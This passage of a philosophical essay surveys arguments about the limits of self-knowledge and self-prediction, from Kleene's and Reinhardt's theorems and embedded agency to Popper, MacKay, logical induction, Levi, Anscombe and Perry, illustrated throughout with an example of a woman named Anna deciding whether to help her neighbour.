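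People still use regress arguments like Royce's to set limits on self-knowledge. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, define being aware of a process as observing it and having a model that predicts it. If a process were aware of itself, they argue, its awareness would be part of the process, so it would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on. Each step uses at least some minimum amount of computing, and every agent has a limited supply. They conclude that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of, though they only sketch a proof.

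If being aware of a process only required having its full instructions, this regress would never start, because the text that C obtains includes the instructions for obtaining it. The argument is more convincing if awareness means tracking every step as it happens, because each act of tracking is then another step to track.

### Code and state

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, discuss agents that are part of the world they reason about. To model this world in every detail, such an agent would have to model itself in every detail, so its self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent. They write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." This seems to contradict Kleene's theorem, yet Demski and Garrabrant rely on the same technique elsewhere, where an agent and its universe are two short programs that refer to each other's code.

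Kleene's theorem gives an agent access to its own code, whereas Demski and Garrabrant describe a model of its state. A program's code is its set of instructions, and its state is everything in its memory at a given moment, including how far it has got. The state can change while the code stays the same, and it can be far larger than the code. For example, given enough memory and time, a three-line program that counts upwards will reach numbers with more digits than the program has characters.

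Suppose an agent's memory consists of 100 switches, and it uses 60 of them for a model of its own state. The memory can be in 2¹⁰⁰ different states, but the model can be in only 2⁶⁰. On average, each state of the model corresponds to about a trillion states of the memory, and the agent cannot tell from its model which of them it is in. The finite map has the same problem. A model that could distinguish every state would need all 100 switches, so it would be the entire memory.

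This calculation assumes that the switches can be in any combination. An agent could avoid the limit by storing everything twice, so that 50 switches always matched the other 50. Either half, together with the rule that the other half matches it, would then describe the whole. The self-printing program relies on similar repetition, since the text of lines 2 and 3 occurs in it twice. But the agent would have to use half its memory for the copy, which it can't do if it needs all its memory for other things.

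An agent that has its code can also be ignorant of what follows from it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions of the universe, and still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. Someone can similarly know all the rules of chess and not know the best move. (Whether an agent could work out its own next choice before making it is a further problem.)

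For a person, the rules by which neurons affect one another might be something like code. Anna could perhaps learn them all, but they might be much the same for her neighbour. Her promise, her resentment and her memory of the full shelves belong to her state. If she wants a list of every memory and every firing neuron, Kleene's theorem doesn't help her, and the size argument does apply. But the size argument shows only that she can't keep the whole list in her head. A large enough computer could store it, and she could look up one part at a time.

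### What a machine can know about its own code

A program can contain its own text without knowing that the text is its own. If someone changed only the list in line 1 of the Python program, it would simply print the wrong text. (Whether an agent could learn from any description which thing it is raises separate problems about first-person thought.) Logicians have studied a machine that does know which program it is, and have found that this knowledge involves a trade-off.

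In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested that, if I am a machine, Gödel's incompleteness theorems may prevent me from knowing which one. William Reinhardt proved a precise version of this in 1986. In *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2018), Alexander gives a short proof and states an assumption that Reinhardt had left implicit.

In the theorem, a machine's knowledge is whatever it would eventually list if asked for everything it knows, in a language that has only arithmetic, logic and the phrase "I know that". The machine is factive if everything on the list is true. A machine that lists nothing is therefore factive, but one that lists every sentence is not, because some sentences are false, such as "zero is different from zero".

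The theorem is about machines that are factive, know basic logic and arithmetic, and know whatever follows from what they know. They also know that they have these logical and arithmetical abilities. There are two further things that such a machine might know:

- It might know its own factivity. For every sentence, it then knows that if it knows the sentence, the sentence is true.
- It might know its own code. Every program has a code number, and for some particular number *e* the machine then knows that program *e* lists exactly what it knows.

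Reinhardt's theorem is that no machine of this kind can know both. The proof assumes that one does and derives a contradiction, using Gödel's method for constructing a sentence D that is true exactly when program *e* does not list D.

1. The machine can prove by arithmetic that D is true exactly when program *e* does not list D.
2. It knows that program *e* lists exactly what it knows. It can therefore conclude that D is true exactly when it does not know D.
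3. Suppose D is false. Then the machine knows D. But the machine knows that whatever it knows is true, so D is true. The supposition refutes itself, and the machine can conclude that D is true.
4. The machine has now proved D from things it knows, so it knows D.
5. Program *e* therefore lists D, which makes D false. But the machine knows D, and everything it knows is true.

If the machine doesn't know its code, it can't take step 2. If it knows its code but not its factivity, it can't take step 3. In that case D is true and the machine doesn't know it, although an outsider who knows that the machine is factive can work it out.

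A machine can know its own code without knowing that it is factive, and vice versa. In 2000, Timothy Carlson proved Reinhardt's conjecture that a machine can know that it is factive and also know that it has *some* code. Such a machine can't know which code it has. Similarly, someone can know that one of her colleagues has taken her umbrella without knowing which one.

In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2018) constructs a machine that knows exactly which program it is but doesn't know that it is factive, meaning that everything it knows is true. He first presented the result in his 2013 dissertation. Roughly, he starts with the usual axioms of logic and arithmetic, leaves out knowledge of factivity, and adds the statement "I am program *n*". For each number *n*, some program lists everything that follows from these axioms. Usually that program is not program *n*, so the added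 statement is false. But Kleene's theorem guarantees that for at least one *n* the two programs have the same output. The machine's statement about itself is then true, and so is everything else it knows, but it cannot know this.

One machine may know what another can't know about itself. Alexander describes a series of machines in which each knows the exact code of all the others and knows that the machines below it are factive. A higher machine can therefore know both facts about a lower one. Nothing about the lower machine is unknowable in principle, just as Anna's sighs were knowable even though only her neighbour noticed them.

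These machines are very unlike people. They know every logical consequence of what they know, however long it would take to work out, whereas Anna could accept all the premises of the proof and never draw the conclusion. They never forget anything or change their minds. They know only about arithmetic and their own knowledge, and they have no moods or motives that they could be mistaken about.

It is also unclear how much an agent loses by not knowing its own factivity. The machine's list contains whatever it *takes* itself to know, so to know that the list is factive, it would have to know that it never makes a mistake. Anna has never known that about herself, and has good evidence against it. She does know, in one sense, that whatever she knows is true, because people don't count a false belief as knowledge. Reinhardt's theorem allows an agent like her to have a full description of her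 code. It rules out only combining that description with a guarantee of her own reliability, which she never had.

### Could an agent tell that nothing was missing?

Someone with a complete description of herself might still wonder whether it was complete. Rathke (2026) argues in *Knowing that you do not know everything* that a rational agent cannot know whether she knows everything.

The argument uses a standard model from game theory. Ω is the set of all possible states of the world, and an event is a set of states. The event that it is raining, for example, is the set of states in which it rains. For any event E, KE is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has occurred. Rathke assumes "Truth", which is factivity again: KE lies inside E, so the agent knows only what is true. Rathke also assumes "Monotonicity", which means that if E lies inside F, then KE lies inside KF, so an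 agent who knows something also knows what follows from it.

Rathke treats the states outside KΩ, written ¬KΩ, as those in which something escapes the agent's knowledge. If in some state she knew she was in ¬KΩ, then by Truth she would be in ¬KΩ. But ¬KΩ lies inside Ω, so by Monotonicity she would also be in KΩ, which is impossible because no state is in both. She can therefore never know that she is in ¬KΩ.

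The proof is correct, but it shows much less than the title suggests. Ω contains every state, so knowing Ω just means knowing that the world is in some state or other. By Monotonicity, an agent who knows any event also knows Ω, so the states in ¬KΩ are the ones in which she knows nothing. Rathke has shown that nobody can know that she knows nothing, which is unsurprising because knowing this would itself be knowing something.

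An agent can easily know that it doesn't know *everything*. Suppose Anna is in a windowless room, and the model has only two states, raining and dry. She can't tell which state she is in, so in both she doesn't know whether it is raining, and she knows that she doesn't know. The example satisfies Truth and Monotonicity.

Rathke's assumptions also do not prevent an agent from knowing that her knowledge is complete. If she knows Ω in every state, she also knows in every state that she knows it. An agent who knows every event whenever it occurs satisfies both assumptions, and she knows that no event in the model occurs without her knowing it.

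Rathke also considers an agent who learns something new. She can discover that she was ignorant before, but according to Rathke she still can't tell whether anything is left to learn. That worry is reasonable, but the model can't represent it. The model fixes the possible states in advance, which leaves out the doubt that there may be a possibility the agent has never thought of. Anna could check every item in a description of her motives and still not know whether it had left out her fear of gossip. To rule that out, she would need a reason to think that her way of compiling the description would have found every motive she has. She has no original to compare the description with, whereas a programmer can compare what the Python program prints with the original file, character by character.

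### Would this be knowledge of oneself as one is?

Suppose Anna turned out to be a program, had all of her code, and knew it was hers. Kant's argument depended on our having to observe ourselves through inner sense. The Python program gets its text without observing itself, because it contains its list from the start. Anna might therefore hope that her code would show her what she is in herself.

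But a photocopier can print a text without knowing anything. Kant would ask how Anna knew that an actual thing matched the code. If she found out by watching herself think, or by reading the output of a machine connected to her, she would be relying on inner or outer sense. If someone had built the information into her, as Alexander builds it into his machine, she would have a true thought about herself but no intuition of the thing it was about. This would not be an intellectual intuition either, because her thinking about the code did not bring it into existence.

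The code also describes steps that happen in a certain order. If temporal order belongs only to how we perceive things, as Kant held, then a description of earlier and later steps describes an appearance. One could reply that the order is only logical, like the order of the lines in a proof. The description would then not depend on time, but Anna still wouldn't know what carries out the steps, as with the sealed calculator.

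The same program can run on silicon chips or mechanical relays, and in principle a crowd of people could carry it out by passing slips of paper. Anna therefore could not learn from her code whether she was a simple substance or a composite one, which the rational psychologists had wanted to know. On Langton's reading of Kant, the code would also leave out her intrinsic nature. On Allison's, there may be no such hidden fact, but the code would still describe her as an object of experience. If Anna had a bigger memory and could store her present state as well, she would have more knowledge of the same kind.

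## From 1950: can an agent predict its own choices or measure its own state?

On Friday evening Anna doesn't know whether she will help her neighbour. If she calculated the answer in advance, knowing it might change what she did. Since 1950 several philosophers have argued that for this reason no agent can predict itself completely. Their arguments are easier to assess with a simpler choice than Anna's.

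### An agent that defies its forecast

Suppose a machine has to press one of two buttons at noon, and a forecast of its choice appears on a screen a minute earlier. The machine reads the forecast and presses the other button, so no forecast on that screen can be correct. Yet anyone who sees the screen and knows how the machine works can predict which button it will press.

By contrast, a machine that ignores the screen and always presses left makes the forecast "left" correct, and one that obeys the screen makes either forecast correct. The screen can show a correct forecast only if there is at least one forecast that would come true when shown to the machine. Mathematicians call such a forecast a fixed point.

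Probabilities sometimes provide a fixed point where a plain "left" or "right" does not. Suppose the screen shows a probability *p* that the machine will press left, and the machine then presses left with probability 1 − *p*. A forecast of 0.5 is correct. A correct forecast always exists if small changes in *p* cause only small changes in the probability that the machine presses left. But if the machine always presses left when *p* is below 0.5 and right otherwise, every forecast is wrong, because the actual probability of left is 1 after any forecast below 0.5 and 0 after any other.

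The machine could also calculate the forecast itself. Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, adapt an argument that Alan Turing used in the 1930s:

1. Suppose a program A can always work out, in a finite time, whether a given program will output 0 or 1 on a given input.
2. Write a program R that takes the text of any program and asks A what that program would output if it received its own text. R then outputs the opposite.
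3. Give R its own text. If A forecasts 0, R outputs 1, and if A forecasts 1, R outputs 0. A is wrong either way, so there is no such program as A.

The proof shows that no single program can forecast every program. It doesn't show that any particular agent is unpredictable, since another program may forecast R. Nayakar and Srikanth also suggest that free will involves something outside physics that no program can compute. This doesn't follow, because for any actual forecasting program, the program that contradicts its forecast is just as mechanical.

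### Forecasts that an agent need not accept

Karl Popper applied similar reasoning to physics in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950). He argued that a calculating machine obeying classical mechanics could not predict all of its own future states. One reason was that describing oneself takes time. Popper compared the machine to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who spends a year writing about the first day of his life and so falls further behind the longer he writes. Another reason was that information about the machine's future could change that future. Popper concluded that even classical physics is indeterministic in a sense.

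He was right that such a machine couldn't keep a complete running description of itself. But the machine that acts against the prediction on its screen still follows fixed rules, so a limit on what a machine can calculate about itself doesn't have to be a gap in the laws that govern it. An agent can also predict some things about itself without predicting everything. For example, a kitchen timer that shows "ten minutes" usually rings ten minutes later.

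Donald MacKay, a physicist who worked on the brain, made a subtler argument in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). He assumed for the sake of argument that the brain is as mechanical as a clock, and that nobody's beliefs change without a change in the brain. Suppose a scientist examines Anna's brain on Friday and calculates that she will help. If Anna hears this and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the scientist examined. The scientist might allow for this and find a forecast that will be true if she believes it. But its truth then depends on her believing it, so she would not be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that Anna is not unconditionally bound to accept any forecast of her choice, even if the scientist can predict that choice.

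MacKay's argument is convincing for a complete description of Anna's brain, because her brain must change when she accepts the description, but it is less convincing for her choice. If she is strongly inclined to help, the forecast "you will help" may be true whether or not she believes it, and then she would be wrong to reject it. MacKay's conclusion holds only when accepting the forecast could change what she does.

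### How much time each party has

Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that a person could defy a forecast even if the predictor kept it secret. Someone who wanted to avoid being predicted could have the same information and ability to calculate as the predictor. They could then repeat the calculation to learn the forecast and do the opposite.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven had assumed both parties could finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, including the avoider's own calculation, while the avoider has to repeat the predictor's. Suppose each needs one minute more than the other has. If the avoider has ten minutes, the predictor needs eleven, but then the avoider needs twelve. However much time one party has, some amount would be enough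 for the other, but it doesn't follow that both can have enough at once.

A similar problem arises when the same agent is both predictor and avoider. If Anna's choice depends on the result of her calculation, she can't predict the choice by running through the whole process in advance, because the process includes the calculation. She would need a shortcut, such as knowing that she always keeps her promises.

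### Prediction by someone else

These arguments apply much less when someone else predicts the agent. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) explains that Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him. She must not tell him the forecast beforehand, but she can seal it in an envelope for him to open after he has acted. Aaronson thinks that if she did this reliably, Bob's view of himself would probably change as much as if he had known the forecasts in advance. Anna's neighbour could do the same by writing "Anna will come" on Friday and showing her the note on Sunday.

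Aaronson thinks physics poses a more serious obstacle. Alice may be unable to collect enough information about Bob's brain without destroying it, since quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state exactly. He considers it an open question whether this matters for predicting people.

Rough predictions are much easier. Aaronson wrote a program that asked people to press the "G" and "H" keys in any order they liked. It looked for patterns in their earlier presses and guessed the next key correctly about 70% of the time. He also describes an experiment by Soon and colleagues, who used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press four seconds or more in advance, and were right about 60% of the time.

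Outside predictors also face general limits. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) derives limits on what physical devices can predict, observe and remember, whatever the laws of physics are. Wolpert takes them to show that Pierre-Simon Laplace was, in a limited sense, wrong to think that enough knowledge of the present would allow error-free prediction of the future. But a device that can't predict everything may still predict what Anna does on Saturday.

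### Measuring a system from inside

An agent normally needs to know something about its present state to calculate what it will do. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem covers classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random. Mayburov (2008), in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse*, notes that in the classical case the observer can vary in fewer independent ways than the whole system. Similarly, the agent with 100 switches could not fit a full model of its state into 60 of them.

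The classical argument needs three assumptions:

- What the observer can tell about the system depends only on the observer's own state.
- The observer is only a part of the system, and the rest can differ while the observer stays the same.
- The observer is trying to find out the system's state at that same moment.

Suppose the system consists of three switches, A, B and C, each set to 0 or 1, and the observer consists of A and B. The whole system has eight possible states and the observer has four. When A and B are both 0, the system may be in state 000 or state 001, and the observer can't tell which. The observer's other three states each leave two possibilities as well.

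Despite the title of Breuer's paper, this doesn't prevent the observer from knowing its own state. Its state when A and B are 0 and 0 differs from its state when they are 0 and 1, so its readings can differ too. It can't read off the setting of C, which is outside it. But C is an ordinary switch that a larger observer outside the system could check, which makes it nothing like Kant's noumenal self.

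The observer may even know the state of the whole system on a particular occasion. If it copies C's setting to B, and knows it has done so, it can work out all three settings, because B and C now match. This is consistent with the theorem, since the copying leaves only four possible states for the system. But the observer has overwritten B's earlier setting, and its conclusion will be wrong as soon as C changes again.

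The theorem applies to Anna if we treat her whole brain as the system and the part that stores what she knows about herself as the observer. If the rest of her brain can vary while that part stays the same, she can't distinguish all of her possible present brain states. This doesn't rule out her knowing whether she is angry, or discovering any particular fact about her brain.

In *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, Breuer (1996) draws a further consequence for quantum mechanics, which is that a measuring device cannot determine whether the joint system of itself and the thing it measures has interference terms. These terms distinguish a quantum superposition from an ordinary situation in which one of several alternatives is true but we don't know which. Mayburov accepts the theorem but disagrees with Breuer about what an observer inside the system would see.

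### Complete self-knowledge and knowledge of other things

*The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) shows that even an observer with a record of its entire state might be unable to learn everything about another object. The paper uses a simplified model of classical particles, each with a position and a momentum. In this model, an observer has complete self-knowledge if its record *is* its full physical state. The paper also assumes that the observer knows how its measurements work without having to store this in the record.

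What such an observer can learn about the object depends on how much it knows about the initial state of its equipment. It also depends on whether it wants to know the object's state before the measurement, its state afterwards, or something that a repeated measurement would confirm:

| Knowledge of the equipment's initial state | Object's state before | Object's state after | Repeatable result |
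|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Partial | Everything | Everything | At most half the variables |
| Complete | Everything | Everything | Everything |

The observer can learn the object's earlier state by exchanging states with it. But the object no longer has that state, so a second measurement would give an unrelated result. With partial knowledge of the equipment, the observer can find the object's exact earlier state with one kind of measurement and its exact later state with another. A repeatable measurement can reveal only half as much, such as the particles' positions but not their momenta.

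An observer whose record includes only its own positions doesn't have a full record of itself, but it can still learn the complete state of another object, provided that it knows the initial state of its equipment and is at least twice as large as the object. So in this model, complete self-knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for complete knowledge of something else.

### Two recent arguments for limits

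Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, argues that any physical agent must have an incomplete model of itself. An agent can preserve information only in a limited number of stable internal states. Each stable state corresponds to a great many microscopic arrangements, a grouping physicists call coarse-graining. If the agent's self-model uses only the stable states, it can't distinguish between arrangements that correspond to the same state. This follows immediately from the assumptions, much as in the example of the three switches.

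Fagan also argues that such an agent can't perfectly predict its own future. The proof relies on two arrangements that correspond to the same stable state now but lead to different stable states later. Such arrangements exist if small differences grow in the right way, which Fagan assumes. A traffic light is a counterexample to the general claim, because many arrangements of its electrons correspond to red, yet they all lead to the same next colour. A traffic light that recorded only its current colour could predict the next one. Similarly, Anna's ignorance of her neurons prevents her from predicting what she will do on Saturday only if the details she doesn't know would affect her choice.

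Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, considers whether an agent could know how far ahead it can predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If ε is the initial error, δ the largest error the agent can accept, λ the rate of growth and *C* a constant, the agent can predict for a time of about

T = (1/λ) log(δ/(Cε)).

If errors double every day, for example, measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. This part is standard. Ganguly's new claim is that an agent can't calculate its own limit for every chaotic environment.

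Ganguly only sketches a proof, relating the problem to Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. The sketch doesn't show how to turn any program into an environment whose prediction limit reveals whether the program stops, and the proof needs that step. Even a complete proof would show only that no single method finds the limit for every environment, so an agent might still find the limit for its own. The result also concerns how far ahead an agent can predict, not which button it will press.

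### A reasoner that knows its own probabilities

There is also a positive result about self-knowledge. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day. The probabilities serve as prices. If a sentence has a probability of 0.7, traders can buy or sell a share in it for 70 cents, and the share pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The program is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can win an unlimited amount from it while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such programs exist.

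Since a program can refer to its own text, some of the sentences are about the inductor's own probabilities. Suppose a list of sentences, one for each day, can be generated efficiently. On day *n*, the inductor gives a probability to the *n*th sentence and another to the claim that this first probability is between, say, 0.6 and 0.8. Over time, the second probability approaches 1 on days when the first is inside that range by some margin, and 0 on days when it is outside by some margin. The margin can shrink towards zero as the days go by. If the inductor kept making mistakes about itself that followed a pattern, a trader could learn the pattern and make money from it.

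The inductor can handle even the sentence "Today my probability for this sentence is below 0.5," which resembles the machine that presses left whenever the forecast is below 0.5. If the inductor's probability is 0.3, the sentence is true, and traders profit by buying a share for 30 cents. If its probability is 0.8, the sentence is false, and they profit by selling. By definition, a trader's orders change continuously with the price, so no trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for a series of such sentences, one per day, the inductor's probabilities converge to 0.5.

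On any given day the sentence is still either true or false. The inductor knows that the probability it assigns to the sentence is very close to 0.5, but not which side of 0.5 it is on. A longer paper by the same researchers, *Logical Induction* (2016), compares this to having a friend with a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Becoming confident that the claim is true would make it false, and vice versa. Your best option is to stay so close to 80% that you can't tell what the scanner will show.

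The inductor knows less about its future beliefs. It doesn't know exactly what they will be, but it learns not to expect them to move in a particular direction on average. If it expected to be more confident in a sentence next week, it would already be more confident today.

These results hold only in the long run. They don't guarantee accuracy about any particular sentence on any particular day, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the inductor may take a very long time to become accurate. The inductor also doesn't make decisions. It can learn to estimate the probability it assigns to Anna helping, but Anna has to decide whether to help.

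### Deliberating and predicting

If Anna could predict her choice with certainty, she would seem to have nothing left to decide. Isaac Levi defended the stronger claim that deliberation crowds out prediction in *The Covenant of Reason* (1997) and elsewhere. In his view, while Anna is deciding whether to help, she can't coherently assign any probability to her helping, though she can still judge how likely various results are if she helps.

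One of Levi's arguments starts from the claim that if Anna is certain she won't do something, it is not an option for her. Suppose she is certain that she will choose rationally. Once she works out that helping is the rational choice, she will be certain that she won't go to the concert, so going will no longer be an option. A theory of rational choice would then have nothing to recommend, because only rational options would be left.

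The argument depends on the assumption that Anna can't do what she is certain she won't do. But she may be certain that she won't throw her neighbour's clock out of the window, even though nothing prevents her. The argument also concerns only certainty, so it doesn't explain why she couldn't think that she will probably help.

Levi's other main argument is about betting. Philosophers often measure someone's confidence by what she would pay for a bet. Suppose a ticket pays £10 if Anna helps her neighbour. If she is 70% confident that she will, £7 should be a fair price. But once she has the ticket, she has £10 more reason to help. If she was nearly undecided before, she could pay £9, help, and be £1 better off. The price she would accept depends on her power to make the ticket pay, so it doesn't measure how confident she was.

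James Joyce replied in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002) that this shows a fault in using bets to measure belief, since Anna may have a degree of confidence that the bet fails to reveal. He also argued that people need beliefs about their own decisions in order to decide at all, and that these beliefs are self-fulfilling. If Anna comes to believe that she has decided to help, the belief helps to make itself true, so she doesn't have to base it on evidence about her past.

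In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek also rejected the main arguments for Levi's view and argued that agents can rationally assign probabilities to their options while deliberating about them. This fits ordinary cases well. If Anna has kept nine of her last ten promises to neighbours, she has good evidence that she will probably keep this one, and she doesn't lose that evidence when she starts to think about the concert.

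Yang Liu and Huw Price argued in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2020) that the two sides often disagree only about words. Levi is right if we define confidence as willingness to bet, but may not be if we define it more broadly. They also pointed out that Joyce allows a deliberating agent to set aside evidence about what she is likely to do, which they take to be Levi's claim in different terms.

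It is still unclear when Anna may set that evidence aside. Someone who has tried ten times to give up smoking may sincerely decide to stop and still have good reason to doubt that she will, because her decision is only one cause of what she does next month. Joyce's view is more plausible for a choice that Anna can carry out at once, such as pressing a button. For Saturday, she would be wise to remember how often she has left early when she was annoyed, and perhaps to tell her friend now to give the concert ticket to someone else.

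Levi seems right that a prediction can't make Anna's decision for her. Sometimes, like the machine that does what its screen shows, she would help if she expected to help and go to the concert if she expected to go. Either prediction would then be correct if she made it, but neither would give her a reason to choose one action over the other. To decide, she has to consider the promise, her neighbour and the music. Kant's claim that she must act under the idea of freedom requires her to treat the decision as hers to make, but she can still have some idea of what she will decide.

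## From 1957: the first-person knowledge that action needs

Halfway down her neighbour's stairs on Saturday morning, Anna knows without looking at her arms that she is carrying a box. She knows this even though she has no complete description of herself and isn't sure why she stayed. Since the 1950s, philosophers have tried to explain this kind of knowledge. They disagree about whether people need it, or any other representation of themselves, to act.

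### Knowing what one is doing without looking

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), called this first-person knowledge "knowledge without observation". Her teacher Ludwig Wittgenstein had used the idea to describe how we know the position of our limbs, and she extended it to our intentions, as *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* explains. I usually know without looking whether my legs are crossed. I may also know in this way why I moved, for example that a noise made me jump. But such knowledge doesn't make a movement intentional. Someone falling asleep may know at once that her leg has jerked, though she didn't jerk it on purpose.

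For Anscombe, an action is intentional if we can ask the agent "Why?" and expect a reason. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* repeats her example of someone who moves his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and pumps water to refill the house's supply. These are all descriptions of one action, and an agent may know her action under some descriptions and not others. Anna knows that she is carrying a box, but not that it contains her neighbour's passport or that its corner is scraping the wallpaper, so she isn't scraping the wallpaper intentionally. Without observation, she knows only a small part of what she is doing.

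Anscombe compared this practical knowledge to a shopping list. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, his mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Anna's knowledge that she is carrying a box is like the list, in that the box is going downstairs because she means to take it there. Anscombe called such knowledge "the cause of what it understands", a phrase she borrowed from Thomas Aquinas.

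Anna's intention doesn't create the box or the stairs, and she needs her senses to find them. Her practical knowledge therefore differs from Kant's intellectual intuition, which would bring its object into existence, though the two may sound alike. Through practical knowledge she also knows only what she is doing, not what she is in herself.

Newstead (2009) reports in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* that critics have called Anscombe's view confused or simply false. A box moving downstairs is a public event, so it is hard to see how anyone could know about it without observing it. Anscombe considered someone who writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. Anscombe said that if the chalk leaves no marks, the mistake is in the performance and not in the judgment. This might suggest that the writer knew only something inner, such as what she was trying to write.

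Ozaltun rejects that reading and quotes John McDowell's view that there is knowledge in intention only if what the agent says is happening really is happening. On this view, the writer knows what she is doing if the chalk works, and otherwise she only thinks she knows. That makes practical knowledge fallible, as perception is. *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* goes further and separates two claims that Anscombe had joined. It accepts that agents have a distinctive kind of thought that aims at producing things, but denies that they always know what they are doing without observation. This fits Anna's case well. She has to watch the stairs to get the box down and to know that it is getting there, but she didn't learn by watching herself that this was what she was trying to do.

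### The ten carbon copies

In the 1970s, the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. In his example, a man presses hard with his pen on a stack of paper and carbon sheets because he wants ten legible copies. He does not know whether the writing is reaching the last sheet. If it is, he is intentionally making ten copies.

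Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements*, defends Anscombe by looking for the argument behind the example. Some things, such as winning a race, are achievements, in the sense that I can't be doing them now unless I will turn out to have done them. Davidson seems to assume two things:

- To know that I am doing something of this kind, I have to know that I will succeed.
- Whatever I am doing intentionally, I can do it without knowing that I will succeed.

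A defender of Anscombe could argue that nobody wins a race intentionally. A runner intentionally runs as fast as she can, and may win as a result, but she doesn't win intentionally any more than someone who picks the right lottery number does. Or the defender could argue that a man who really is making ten copies intentionally does know that he will end up with ten.

Neither reply is fully convincing. Unlike a lottery player, the man with the pen presses harder because doing so improves his chances. The second reply gives him knowledge that he would sincerely deny having. His problem is also probably not about the future. If the telephone rings after three lines and he never finishes, we can still say that he *was* making ten copies. His uncertainty is about whether the pen is marking the tenth sheet now.

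Davidson conceded, however, that an agent knows what he is intentionally doing under *some* description. The man knows he is writing and pressing hard. The example doesn't refute this weaker claim, which is more relevant to what action requires. Anna can help her neighbour move out before the landlord's deadline without knowing whether they will finish in time, as long as she knows she is carrying boxes.

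### Referring to oneself without identifying oneself

When Anna says "I am carrying a box", she seems to know that she is the one carrying it. In *Self-Reference and Self-Awareness* (1968), the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that such knowledge often doesn't depend on identifying anyone.

Suppose Anna and her neighbour are carrying a sofa, with their hands overlapping, and Anna sees blood on a finger. She says "I'm bleeding", but the finger is her neighbour's. She is right that somebody is bleeding but wrong about who. She can't make this mistake about a pain she feels. It would make no sense for her to think, "Somebody is in pain, but is it me?" Jenann Ismael, in *Me, again*, quotes Shoemaker's remark that when I say "I feel pain" or "I see a canary", I have not first identified something as myself. I could be wrong that the bird is a canary, but not about who seems to see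 it.

Shoemaker also argued that some self-knowledge must be like this, using the regress that Henrich found in Fichte. Anna can't recognise herself on a security monitor unless she already knows something about herself. Kant had also held that "I" refers to the subject without describing it, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of his insights about self-consciousness did not reappear until the 1960s and 1970s.

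Anna can't be wrong about who is in pain because she hasn't used any description that could fit the wrong person. For the same reason, as Kant saw, she learns nothing about her nature from her certainty.

Anscombe later drew a more radical conclusion in "The First Person" (1975), where she argued that "I" does not refer to anything. *What am I and What am I doing?* argues that nobody can consistently accept the account of action in *Intention* and reject this conclusion. But her conclusion is hard to accept. When Anna says "I am carrying a box" and her neighbour says "Anna is carrying a box", they agree, and the natural explanation is that both are talking about Anna.

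### The shopper who was making a mess

John Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, argued that "I" is not shorthand for a description. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap, until Perry realised that he was the shopper. He then stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart.

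He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped because he came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess". Perry tried to replace the "I":

- His name doesn't explain why he stopped. If he had believed only that John Perry was making a mess, he would also have needed to believe "I am John Perry", which brings back the "I".
- A description has the same problem. He might think of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, but he would have to believe that *he* was that philosopher. He might also have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different shop. The description would then be false of him, though he would still be right that he was making a mess.
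- Nor is it enough to have a belief about the right person. If Perry had seen himself in a mirror without recognising himself, he could have pointed and truly said "He is making a mess". He would then have walked faster to catch up.

"Now" and "here" raise the same problem. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon may still be sitting in his office at noon, and get up only when he thinks "It starts *now*". Two lost hikers might agree with every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about which lake they are looking at. Philosophers call such words indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, when and where.

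Perry's solution was to separate *what* someone believes from the state she is in when she believes it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, so we can expect them all to check their carts, even though they believe different things, each about a different person. Another shopper can believe exactly what Perry believed, that Perry is making a mess, but not by being in the "I" state. To explain what people do, we need to know which state they are in.

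### Two gods who know everything except who they are

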